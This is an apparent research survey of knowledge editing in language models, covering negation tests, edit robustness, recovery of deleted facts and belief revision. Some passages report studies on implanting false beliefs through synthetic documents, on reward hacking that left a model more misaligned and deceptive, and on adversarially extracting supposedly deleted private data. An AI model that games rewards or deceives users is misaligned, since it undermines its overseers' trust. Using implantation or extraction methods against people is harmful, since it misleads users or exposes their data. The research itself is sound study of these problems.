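Even under strict scoring, an edited model may give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue for two different reasons. It may have learned the new fact in a way that lets it answer other questions, so that it also accepts the statement "Darrieux's mother tongue is English" as true. Or the edit may only have linked the word "English" to her name. Rewording the question doesn't distinguish these cases, because the new version still contains her name and the expected answer is still "English". A tester needs questions about Darrieux to which "English" is the wrong answer, or questions that depend on the new fact but have a different answer.

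*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* tests MEMIT on questions for which the edit's new answer is wrong. When the questions kept the edited subject but asked about something else, as one might ask for Darrieux's profession, the new answer was more probable than the correct one in 73% of cases on a Llama model, 70% on Mistral and 75% on Qwen. When the questions kept the relation but changed the subject, the figures were 18% to 21%. The edit had attached the new answer mostly to the subject's name. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing (2024)* compares GPT-J before and after ROME edits, on multi-step questions where the new object is normally not a possible answer. The new object's average probability rose from 0.27% to 41.03%.

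### Editing and adversarial attacks

Liu and colleagues argue that we should expect such shortcuts because of how editing works. An editor computes the smallest change that forces a given output, as in ROME's calculation of the new weights. Adversarial attacks on image classifiers solve much the same problem, except that they change the input instead of the weights. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Swapping the panda for a gibbon would work, but so does adding faint noise that means nothing to a human viewer. The success of these attacks shows that there are many ways to get a chosen output from a neural network through small changes that have nothing to do with meaning.

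Liu and colleagues then find that nothing in the editing objective prevents these shortcuts. The objective specifies when the model should produce "English" but includes no examples of when it shouldn't. The usual measure of edit success can't reveal the problem either, because it only counts prompts for which the new answer is correct.

This is slightly too strong, because ROME does penalise changes in how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a", and CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts partly serve as negative cases, since "English" is wrong for Montesquieu. But the penalty covers one short phrase, and the neighbourhood prompts are all about other people, so most wrong answers about Darrieux herself are neither penalised nor tested. The analogy also shows only that an edit could work through a shortcut, and experiments are needed to show whether edits actually do.

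### Edits and questions with "not"

Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made 2,000 edits with each method, in batches of 100. The facts came from CounterFact, ZsRE, Wiki-CounterFact and MQuAKE, a dataset built for multi-step questions.

Researchers wrote each edit in a positive form ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English") and a negated one ("... is not English"), and did the same with the test prompts. For all four combinations, they counted how often the model's output was exactly "English". That answer is correct if the edit and the prompt both contain "not" or both omit it, but contradicts the edit if only one contains it.

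The table gives unweighted percentage averages over the nine methods for Llama 3 8B. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model had to judge whether the edited statement was true or false.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" | Statement called true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact | 97.5 | 71.9 | 97.3 | 82.4 | 63.2 |
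| ZsRE | 95.2 | 86.6 | 94.6 | 86.2 | 64.9 |
| MQuAKE | 92.4 | 59.0 | 91.8 | 77.2 | 29.5 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 73.2 | 6.2 | 69.4 | 44.6 | 60.6 |

On CounterFact, a model edited to give English as Darrieux's mother tongue will usually also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The choice of method makes little difference. MEMIT-LTI, which adds constraints meant to reduce this kind of overfitting, had the best (lowest) score, 66.9%, only 2.3 points below the next method.

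Wiki-CounterFact is an exception. In Liu and colleagues' results, the edited Llama model gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of its negated prompts, and Qwen to 2% to 15%. The new answer was still more probable than the old one in 76% to 81% of those prompts on Llama, so the association remains but no longer determines what the model writes. These results contradict the paper's statements that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets and that errors of this kind are usually more common on Wiki-CounterFact than elsewhere.

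The results for negated edits are more striking. Someone who learns only that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English has no reason to doubt that it is French. Yet after negated edits like this one, Llama 3 answered the plain prompt with the negated word (here, "English") in 82% of the CounterFact cases. Raising the word's probability after "is not" had also raised it after "is".

In the true-or-false test, the model was prompted to act as a strict fact-checker and reply with one word. Qwen did worse than Llama, accepting as true only 27% to 37% of the edited CounterFact statements, depending on the method. The same methods scored 65% to 94% on the ordinary prompt. Liu and colleagues consider the two tasks about equally hard and conclude that the edits don't encode the meaning of the fact.

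That conclusion needs a control that measures how often an unedited model accepts statements of facts that it can complete correctly. The scoring also lowers the result a little, because it leaves out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit but keeps those that went from true to false. Although the paper is about missing negative cases, this test has none. The expected reply is always "true", so a model that replied "true" to everything would get full marks.

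### How unedited models handle negation

Liu and colleagues report no scores for unedited models on the negated prompts, which makes the 72% hard to interpret. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide an approximate baseline in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They asked eight models ordinary questions and negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and counted how often a model that had answered the ordinary question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. The averages ranged from 37% to 71%. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

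Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Llama model that Liu and colleagues edited, had the highest average. It repeated its answer 57% of the time on one of the study's two sets of factual questions and 86.5% of the time on the other. The edited Llama 3 gave its new answer to 72% of the negated CounterFact prompts and 87% of the negated ZsRE prompts. The questions and wording differ, so one can't subtract one figure from the other, but an edited fact doesn't seem to fare much worse under negation than a fact the model learned in training.

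The way models process negation may explain why. In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found that "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve the usual answer and strengthens a stock alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" for a capital. One important head's attention to the words that carry the answer (here "Spain") fell from 36% to 9% when the model avoided the usual answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated that answer. Failures were more common when the model was more confident of its original answer. A ROME edit makes the model very confident of the new answer, so the model would probably repeat it often even if the edit had worked perfectly.

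There is also a structural reason, which is that these models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. Locate-then-edit methods write the fact at that token, so the edited layer returns the same value there for both prompts. Any difference has to arise at later tokens. The same holds for a fact learned in training, to the extent that the model retrieves it through the subject's hidden state.

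Negation also causes errors in other tasks. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) tested how well unedited models detect false answers. On one question-answering set, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3% when a single "not" reversed the meaning of each answer.

The best-known result in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* is that edited models ignore "not" in a question, which is weak evidence for shortcuts. The negated edits are better evidence, because the unedited Llama 3 almost never gives CounterFact's new answers to plain prompts, and a general weakness with "not" in questions can't explain the 82%. The results for other questions about the same subject are stronger evidence still, because those questions involve no negation.

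### Would negative examples repair the fault?

One could add "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not French" to the edit, or train the model against "English" in prompts where it is wrong. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* gives a reason why this might cure only the cases it covers. Let p be the distribution of text used for the edit, and let the edited model P_θ′ fit it perfectly:

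$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, P_{\theta'}\right) = 0$$

If a prompt z never occurs in the edit data, then p(z) = 0, and the condition does not constrain how the model continues z. Many models therefore satisfy the condition but continue z differently. In the Darrieux example, the data fit the rule "her mother tongue is English" and the rule "after her name, say English" equally well. Adding the negated sentence to the data excludes some of the bad models, but the answer to the question about her profession remains unconstrained until someone adds that question too.

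Taken alone, this argument would apply to all training, since all training uses finite text, yet language models still cope with sentences they have never seen. Inductive bias, meaning the tendencies that come from the starting weights, the choice of layer and the optimisation method, determines which of the candidate models results. The paper accepts this but argues that researchers understand these tendencies poorly and that locate-then-edit methods seem to favour the cruder rule.

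Yoon and colleagues used negative training to repair how a model handles negation in general, and made no factual edits. They trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from one dataset and tested it on that dataset and five others. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% on the training dataset. But the model had replaced one shortcut with another, falling back on a few stock replies, and a measure of answer diversity dropped from 91% to 8%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed every answer, but 57% of the new answers were of the wrong type, such as something other than a city when the question asked for a city.

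Their own method worked better. It amplifies the shift that "not" already causes in the model's predictions, and corrects more strongly where the model is more confident. The share of changed answers rose to 97% on the training dataset and from 47% to 85% on the others, while average performance on four general tests fell by only 0.4 points. If editing's trouble with "not" comes from the original model, training the model this way before editing may help more than adding a negated sentence to each edit. Seo and colleagues used AlphaEdit to write negated statements directly into models, but this did not solve the problem.

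In defense of editing, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* reports that recent chat models edited with classic methods often use the new fact fluently and correctly when questioned in ordinary conversation. It proposes that the edit only has to make the fact available, and the model's own reasoning then combines it with other knowledge. Older tests left no room for reasoning because they asked for the answer as the immediate continuation of an unfinished sentence. If so, a name-bound edit would be less harmful in practice, at least when the model reasons its way to the right relation.

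### Does the argument cover other ways of editing?

Liu and colleagues tested only locate-then-edit methods. They set aside learned editors, which they consider burdensome to retrain, and added modules and memories, which grow with every new fact. Their claim about minimal changes might still apply to other methods. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization (2025)* describes locate-then-edit as an unusual form of fine-tuning. If so, the gradient search for the new value is what favors a shortcut, and ordinary fine-tuning on a single sentence favors one too. But fine-tuning doesn't have to act through the subject's last token, so a fine-tuned model could in principle make use of the word "not".

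Among memory-based editors, GRACE could easily develop the same fault, because it learns a replacement hidden state for each edit. An editor that puts the new fact in the prompt as text should be less prone to it, because the model processes the whole sentence, including any "not". Its errors would be the ordinary ones that models make with any text. Liu and colleagues did not test either kind of editor.

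### Measuring how deeply a model believes a fact

If the trouble comes from stating a fact in only one sentence, showing the model the fact in many settings should help. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared such a method with weight edits and prompting. They define belief depth as how much an inserted fact behaves like one learned in the model's original training, and leave aside whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. The model should use a deeply held fact in tasks only indirectly related to it (generality), maintain it under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and represent it internally much as it represents true statements.

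The study used 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others contradicted known events, or were technical claims that sound right, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it holds, and then inserted it into Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

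- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and the most effective one went into the comparison.
- **AlphaEdit.** Claude split the description into single-sentence claims and rewrote each one with a subject, an old object and a new object.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A language model planned and wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model on them through LoRA. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact.

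One inserted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text containing the inserted fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. A judge model classified each reply as fitting the false fact or the true one, and unclear replies did not count.

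Prompted models used the false facts in these tasks but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often teaching the model only one aspect of a fact. Models also used facts learned from synthetic documents in the indirect tasks, and all but the most implausible of these facts held up in every robustness test. Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, kept its inserted facts even after about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning.

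The test was hardest for AlphaEdit, which was designed for short triples but here had to insert a whole story. Claims such as the exact margin of a Kansas referendum have long subjects and objects, which make the hidden state that serves as the key less distinct. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about edits like Darrieux's. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of every claim did not consistently improve its results, so lack of data wasn't the only problem.

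Slocum and colleagues also kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how varied they were. When they asked the model about the fact directly, training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents, but it did much worse on the indirect tests. This is probably the clearest sign that direct questions can't measure whether a model has learned a fact. It also fits the argument about undetermined prompts, because varied documents leave the answers to fewer kinds of question undetermined. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough to implant the false fact.

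**Internal representations.** A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states. Slocum and colleagues trained one to separate true from false general statements, then applied it to the inserted facts. After synthetic document training, the probe mostly classified the inserted version as true and the original as false, again except for the most implausible facts. It gave the same result after prompting, even though prompted models stopped asserting the inserted facts under pressure, so a model can pass this probe without holding a robust belief.

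In a harder test, the researchers inserted 20 false and 20 true facts together into Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to tell the false ones from the true ones. They tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five that contradicted known recent events. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than normal web text and the probes may have picked up on that.

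The method works less well on false facts that the model finds implausible. The probability the model assigned to a false fact before training explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. The model trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to check a text that stated it.

### Later training and side effects

All these behavioural tests examine the model without training it further. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an inserted belief also affects what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training can become misaligned in other ways, such as deceiving users. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment.

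Jose and Stastny put that message into about 56,000 synthetic documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The model then passed belief-depth tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, including debate and hostile prompts. But when it learned to exploit faulty coding tests, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five. The instruction given during training did work.

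In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, a connection the model did not already make. After the same training on coding tests, the model gave consequentialist reasons far more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents, at this scale, can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. Their evidence comes from one model and one training environment, and it concerns an attitude to a behaviour more than a fact about the world. But most factual edits are also meant to replace an old association.

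Synthetic documents can also teach more than intended. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that models trained on them began to treat unrelated fictional things as real. Most of the documents described behaviours to install in a model, such as self-promotion. After training, Qwen3 14B's estimate of the chance that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%. Its estimate for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. The documents present invented names as real, and the model may have learned to treat other invented names the same way.

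Nutter and colleagues suspect that the damage arises because the documents interfere with the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. Their remedy, called grafting, trains on the documents before that stage and adds the resulting weight change to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta_{\text{SDF}}$$

Here θ_post is the assistant's weights and Δ_SDF is the change learned on the raw model. With grafting, the figures fell to 18% for the Tyrell Corporation and 25% for Harry Potter. In a test of five false facts, grafting installed them a little less strongly (82 versus 93 out of 100) but avoided 73% of the drift on made-up names and 94% of the loss in general ability.

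A simpler precaution, which Slocum and colleagues had already used, is to begin each synthetic document with a special tag that the model does not learn to produce. In one of Nutter and colleagues' experiments without grafting, the tag cut the average belief in made-up things from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the trained behaviour.

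## Whether the old fact is gone

An edit can give a model a new answer without removing the old one. After the Darrieux edit, a model may complete the edit prompt with "English" but still produce "French" when the conversation moves to French cinema. Making "English" more probable after the edit prompt lowers the probability of "French" there, but ROME's objective does not require finding other weights that also lead to "French".

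How much it matters whether the old fact is gone depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone who updates the name of a prime minister needs the model to use the new name reliably, and any remaining trace of the old name does no harm unless the model uses it instead. When the goal is to delete a home address, the model's new answer doesn't matter as long as nobody can extract the address. Ordinary questions can reasonably test the first edit, but testing the second requires actively trying to recover the address.

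### Putting a sentence before the question

Most tests put little or no text related to the fact before the edit prompt. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called CHED that adds a related sentence before the prompt. They took 21,782 edits from CounterFact and used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find words connected with the subject, the old answer or the new answer. They kept rare, closely connected words, and GPT-4o mini wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each. For example, one edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, and one of its added sentences is about FIBA, the international basketball federation. Other sentences name the subject or one of the two answers directly.

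An edit succeeds only if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new answer and not the old one. The table shows the percentage of successful edits on Llama 3 8B, with 1,000 edits per method. CoRE is Park and colleagues' own editor.

| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Word related to the subject | 0.9 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Word related to the old answer | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
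| Old answer itself | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Word related to the new answer | 13.0 | 88.0 | 93.2 |
| New answer itself | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |

Language models tend to reuse words from the text they are given. The unedited model never learned that Jordan plays soccer, but when the sentence contains the new answer, it gives that answer and omits the old one 40.1% of the time. MEMIT's fall to 46.4% may therefore be partly due to repetition of the old answer. A correct reply that mentions basketball in passing would also fail under the rule. The 72.7% result is better evidence that the old fact survives, because those sentences are built around a different word.

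Park and colleagues also ran a test that graded only the first ten tokens of the output. MEMIT scored 86.5% after words related to the old answer, so the old answer often seems to turn up after that point. When the same sentences appeared in a user's chat message, the score was 73.9%, compared with 85.2% for sentences built around random words.

CoRE modifies MEMIT's search for the new value. It places combinations of the subject, the old answer and the new answer before the edit prompt, and adds a penalty for hidden states that differ from one such opening to another:

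$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\|^{2}$$

Here h_i is the hidden state after opening i, L the number of layers, D the length of the vector and λ the strength of the penalty. This makes the new answer more stable but doesn't remove the old one.

### Remembering the old answer or copying it

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text is added before the prompt. They tried adding a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question such as "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?" The table shows the percentage of CounterFact prompts for which Llama 3 8B then gave the old answer. PMET is closely related to MEMIT.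 All five editors had edit success of at least 94.9% on the same facts.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues kept a test item only if a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned to the old answer on it. The table therefore compares editors on hard cases, and its figures aren't failure rates for edits in general. AlphaEdit wasn't used to select the items, yet it returned to the old answer more often than ROME after two of the three openings. On Qwen2.5 7B, it didn't do so more often than ROME after any of them.

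The study also found that the old answer entered through a few attention heads in the last layers. In the early layers, the new answer ranked above the old one at the subject's last token, where ROME and MEMIT write their edits, even when the model went on to give the old answer. Switching off those attention heads in a ROME-edited Llama 3 lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the new answer's only from 16.5% to 20.7%.

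Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads carry the original knowledge. However, the openings normally contain the old answer, and attention heads can copy words from earlier text, so some of this may again be repetition. One could test this by putting a third answer, such as "Italian", in the openings and counting how often the model repeats it.

In an earlier study, *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) largely avoid the problem. They placed the subject's Wikipedia profile before the prompt, after removing the old answer from it. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME's success on CounterFact fell from 99.9% to 55.7%, and the old answer appeared in 26.3% of outputs. For MEMIT, success fell to 81.2% and the old answer appeared in 14.5%. Simply rewording the prompt, without the profile, had brought back the old answer only about 2% of the time. The profile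 may contain clues, such as a birthplace in France, but the model still has to supply "French" itself. Ma and colleagues conclude that editing suppresses old answers rather than erasing them.

They also found that facts about well-known subjects are harder to edit robustly. For subjects with the most-visited Wikipedia pages, ROME's success on reworded prompts was about 14 points below its average. The subjects in CounterFact and ZsRE are mostly more obscure than those in ordinary question-answering sets, so these standard tests probably understate how hard it is to displace old facts.

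### Asking the model to reconsider

Users often question a model's answers, and Ma and colleagues imitated this with two prompts, one that only doubts the edited fact and one that rejects it and suggests the old answer. ROME's success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat fell to 16.9%, and the old answer appeared in 40.7% of outputs. MEMIT's success rate was 24.2%. IKE, which edits through the prompt, succeeded only 1.3% of the time, so this weakness isn't limited to weight edits.

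One of the prompts supplies the old answer, so some of these models may just be giving in to the user. To check this, one could raise the same doubts about facts the models learned in training and see how often they give those up.

Ma and colleagues ran a smaller test that was closer to normal use. They made 50 successful MEMIT edits, and for each one GPT-4 played a user who chatted about related topics without stating the new answer. Human annotators found that the model went back to the old answer in 38% of the conversations, and in another 22% it withdrew the new answer without settling on either. One model had been edited to name Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*, and its answers became confused after the conversation reached Dawkins's work as a biologist.

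More recent results suggest that resistance to doubt doesn't require erasure. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared editing methods on 120 CounterFact edits, using the same two kinds of doubt. On Llama 2 7B, ROME scored 0.03 and 0.41 out of 1, and MEMIT scored 0.12 and 0.54. Their own method, MEGA, scored 1.00 and 0.97. MEGA uses activation steering, shifting the model's hidden states while the model runs. A detector checks whether a prompt concerns the edited fact, and if it doesn't, the original model answers without steering.

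So MEGA resists doubt best even though it leaves in place every weight that encodes the old fact. That is fine for correcting a fact, but for deleting one it would be useless against anyone who has the weights and can switch off the steering. The test is also small and uses two old models.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, which gives the old fact more chances to come up. Once the model has written the old fact down, it is part of the text that shapes the answer, much like an added sentence in CHED.

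Ren and colleagues tested single edits on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a text-only reasoning model. On ZsRE facts with free-form answers, edits succeeded 43% of the time with AlphaEdit and 36% with ROME, compared with 85% for an editor that retrieves the new fact and places it in the prompt. In the cases they examined closely, the edited model produced the right next token but then returned to outdated knowledge as it reasoned. Some models also produced made-up explanations that made their reasoning look coherent.

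*CRANE* describes three ways edits fail in reasoning models that also take images. Its main test model, Vision-R1, is trained to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections.

The first is a broken reasoning format. After editing with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of Vision-R1's outputs kept the required format, and with WISE 68% were garbled or repetitive. With IKE, 85.5% kept it. A model can still give the new answer when its format is broken. In cases where the question came with a new photo and the image didn't contradict the edit, LoRA-edited models gave the new answer and, according to the judge, relied on the edit in their reasoning 73.4% of the time.

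The second failure is an open contradiction between the old and new facts. The model's reasoning includes the edited fact and a statement that the image shows something else, and the model rejects the edit. For example, the edit identifies a film as *Primary Colors*, but the image is a poster that reads "Apollo 13". With IKE, Vision-R1's success rate was 57.2% when the image was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when it wasn't. LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning, scored 99.7% and 92.3%.

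*CRANE* attributes this difference to reasoning, but its own results don't clearly support that. Qwen2.5-VL, which has no built-in reasoning stage either, scored even lower than Vision-R1, with 23.7% and 6.1%. The images also complicate the comparison with text-only models. A model that rejects an edit because a poster shows a different title may be relying on the poster rather than on an old fact in its weights.

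The third failure is that an edit can work on the original question but not on variations of it. After editing with GRACE, Qwen2.5-VL gave the new answer to 91.2% of the original questions, but to only 0.2% of rewordings and 0.3% of questions with a different photo of the same subject. With LoRA, all three figures stayed above 92%.

The proposed remedy, also called CRANE, retrieves the relevant edit and trains the model to use it. When the image and the edit conflict, training rewards the model for describing what the image shows, writing a word such as "however", and then following the edit. Success in these cases reached 96.9%. The old fact remains, but the model learns to prefer the new one. This training makes sense only if the supplied facts are trustworthy, since it teaches the model to follow them even when the image contradicts them.

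Reasoning doesn't always restore the old fact. When Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach Qwen3 32B that cakes bake at 450°F, the model could mention in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice and still answer 450°F. Models rarely changed an answer they had reached early in their reasoning, whether it was true or false. *EngramEdit* (2026) also reports that edits carry through step-by-step reasoning. The method stores the new facts in a conditional memory, and reasoning steps can activate its entries as each fact comes up. In tests with edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases, it outperformed other editors even on questions that combine four facts.

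### Deleting sensitive information

Deletion needs a stricter test because recovering the fact even once can cause harm. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) counted a fact as recovered if it appeared anywhere in a short list of candidates extracted from the model, with 20 candidates in their main results. An attacker might be able to try 20 passwords, or harass someone through several possible email addresses. Someone who asked for their work address to be deleted could also reasonably complain if the model reliably produced a list that included it.

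Patil and colleagues used ROME and similar methods to delete individual facts. They then recovered up to 38% of the supposedly deleted facts with access to the model's internals, and 29% with access only to prompts and outputs. A defence designed against one form of attack cut that attack's success rate from 38% to 2.4%, but such defences did less well against attacks they weren't designed for, and no defence worked against every attack.

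These figures date from 2023 and come from older models, so they are a poor guide to the exact rate today. Xie and colleagues later found a similar weakness in unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain information. They used Llama 3.2 3B and selected cases in which the model first declined to answer but gave the original information under an adversarial prompt. As with superficial edits, the information came back through attention heads in the late layers. Because they selected only these cases, the study gives no overall recovery rate, but it shows that a model can refuse to give information it still retains.

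Patil and colleagues prefer deleting information from a model's weights over training the model to refuse, because a model that refuses may still contain the information. This is a good reason to try deletion, but their results show that a weight edit can also leave the information in place. If outsiders can download the weights, the developer can't rely on filters or access limits either.

### When the old answer should remain

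People also remember what they used to believe after they learn something new. Someone who knows that Donald Trump became US president in January 2025 should still be able to say that Joe Biden was president in 2023. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that editing such a fact should make the new answer current and keep the old one for the period when it was true.

*History Matters* (2023) reports that ordinary edits cause severe forgetting of the historical fact, so an edited model may name Trump even when asked who was president in 2023. The old answer can also still come back where it is wrong. *History Matters* proposes editing in both facts, each with its date.

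Huang and colleagues explain why separate edits for each date don't work well with locate-then-edit methods. Let k_new and k_old be the keys at the subject's last token when the prompt mentions a new or an old date. For any weight change ΔW,

$$\|\Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}}\| \le \|\Delta W\|\,\|k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}}\|$$

The two keys are nearly the same, so the edited layer returns nearly the same value for both dates, just as it does for "is" and "is not" when they come after the subject. The model brings in the date later, through attention.

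PRISM Edit makes use of this by searching for one value that gives the right answer in each context. With d as the change to the hidden state, it looks for the d that gives the smallest total of four terms:

$$\min_{d}\ \left[L_1(d) + w\,L_2(d) + L_3(d) + R(d)\right]$$

The first two losses push the model toward the new answer after a new date and the old answer after an old one, and w sets the weight of the old answer. The third pushes it toward the new answer when the prompt has no date, and R limits side effects. Huang and colleagues tested the method on TimeConflict, a dataset of 22,708 changes across 24 relations, with dates exact to the day. On Llama 3, they report that it beat the best earlier method by 23.3 points in temporal consistency and 33.7 points in accuracy on undated questions. Cutting the early attention route that carries the date in an edited model lowered consistency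 from 74.0 to 23.0 but left answers to undated questions unchanged, which supports their explanation.

A dated update, which keeps the old answer for the period when it was true, is the right aim for officeholders, employers, business addresses and other facts that were once true. CHED's rule is too strict for these, because it would fail a model for correctly writing that Trump succeeded Biden. An answer that was never true has no such period, but it can safely remain in the model as a common mistake, provided the model doesn't revert to it when questioned. Erasure is necessary for private data and for dangerous knowledge that the model should not be able to reveal, but the evidence so far doesn't justify relying on a weight edit alone to achieve it.

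## What else should change when one fact changes

Suppose an edit makes a model reliably give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. Some related answers clearly have to change too, such as the language family her mother tongue belongs to. It is harder to settle whether she still grew up in France, or whether her parents spoke English at home. A tester needs an answer key to grade the model on these questions, but the edit specifies only a subject, a relation and a new object.

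### Belief revision

Philosophers study this problem as belief revision, or how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The classical account is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It describes an agent whose beliefs form a logically consistent set of sentences. If new information is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent adds it. If it contradicts them, the agent has to give up some beliefs, preferably those with little explanatory power or informational value.

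Suppose an agent believes that Darrieux grew up in France and that everyone who grows up in France has French as a mother tongue. If the agent then learns that her mother tongue is English, it must drop at least one of these beliefs. Logic doesn't determine which, and philosophers have not agreed on a rule that does.

AGM covers only outright belief. Bayesian theories use degrees of belief, or credences, and update the credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E by Bayes' rule:

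$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of Darrieux's mother tongue being English is 2% if she grew up in France and 60% if she didn't. After learning that her mother tongue is English, an agent who was 95% sure she grew up in France should be 39% sure, and an agent who was 99% sure should be 77% sure. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they now disagree about whether she is likely to have grown up in France.

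### Twelve problems with model editing

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that editing research adopted the goals of belief revision and inherited its unsolved problems. They intend their critique to help editing work by giving it a sounder basis. They group twelve problems under three headings.

| Heading | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Defining the task | Background beliefs; many possible worlds; accepting any edit, however far-reaching; missing context; how much effort coherence is worth |
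| Building tests | Probable consequences are hard to label; many test facts are vague; correcting errors requires questions that a given model gets wrong |
| Assuming that models have editable beliefs | Agent or simulator of agents; agent or database; no learned way to revise beliefs; no clear place to edit credences |

**Background beliefs.** Hase and colleagues illustrate this problem with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects are unseen. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that exactly one unseen object is a non-black raven. If the only unseen object turns out to be a green apple, the agent's confidence that all ravens are black rises from 90% to 100%. If there are 100 unseen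 objects and one turns out to be a green apple, it rises to about 90.1%.

A language model also has background beliefs. When an edited model draws a surprising conclusion, the edit may have failed, or the conclusion may be reasonable given the model's other beliefs. To tell which, a tester would first have to find out the relevant beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had done so.

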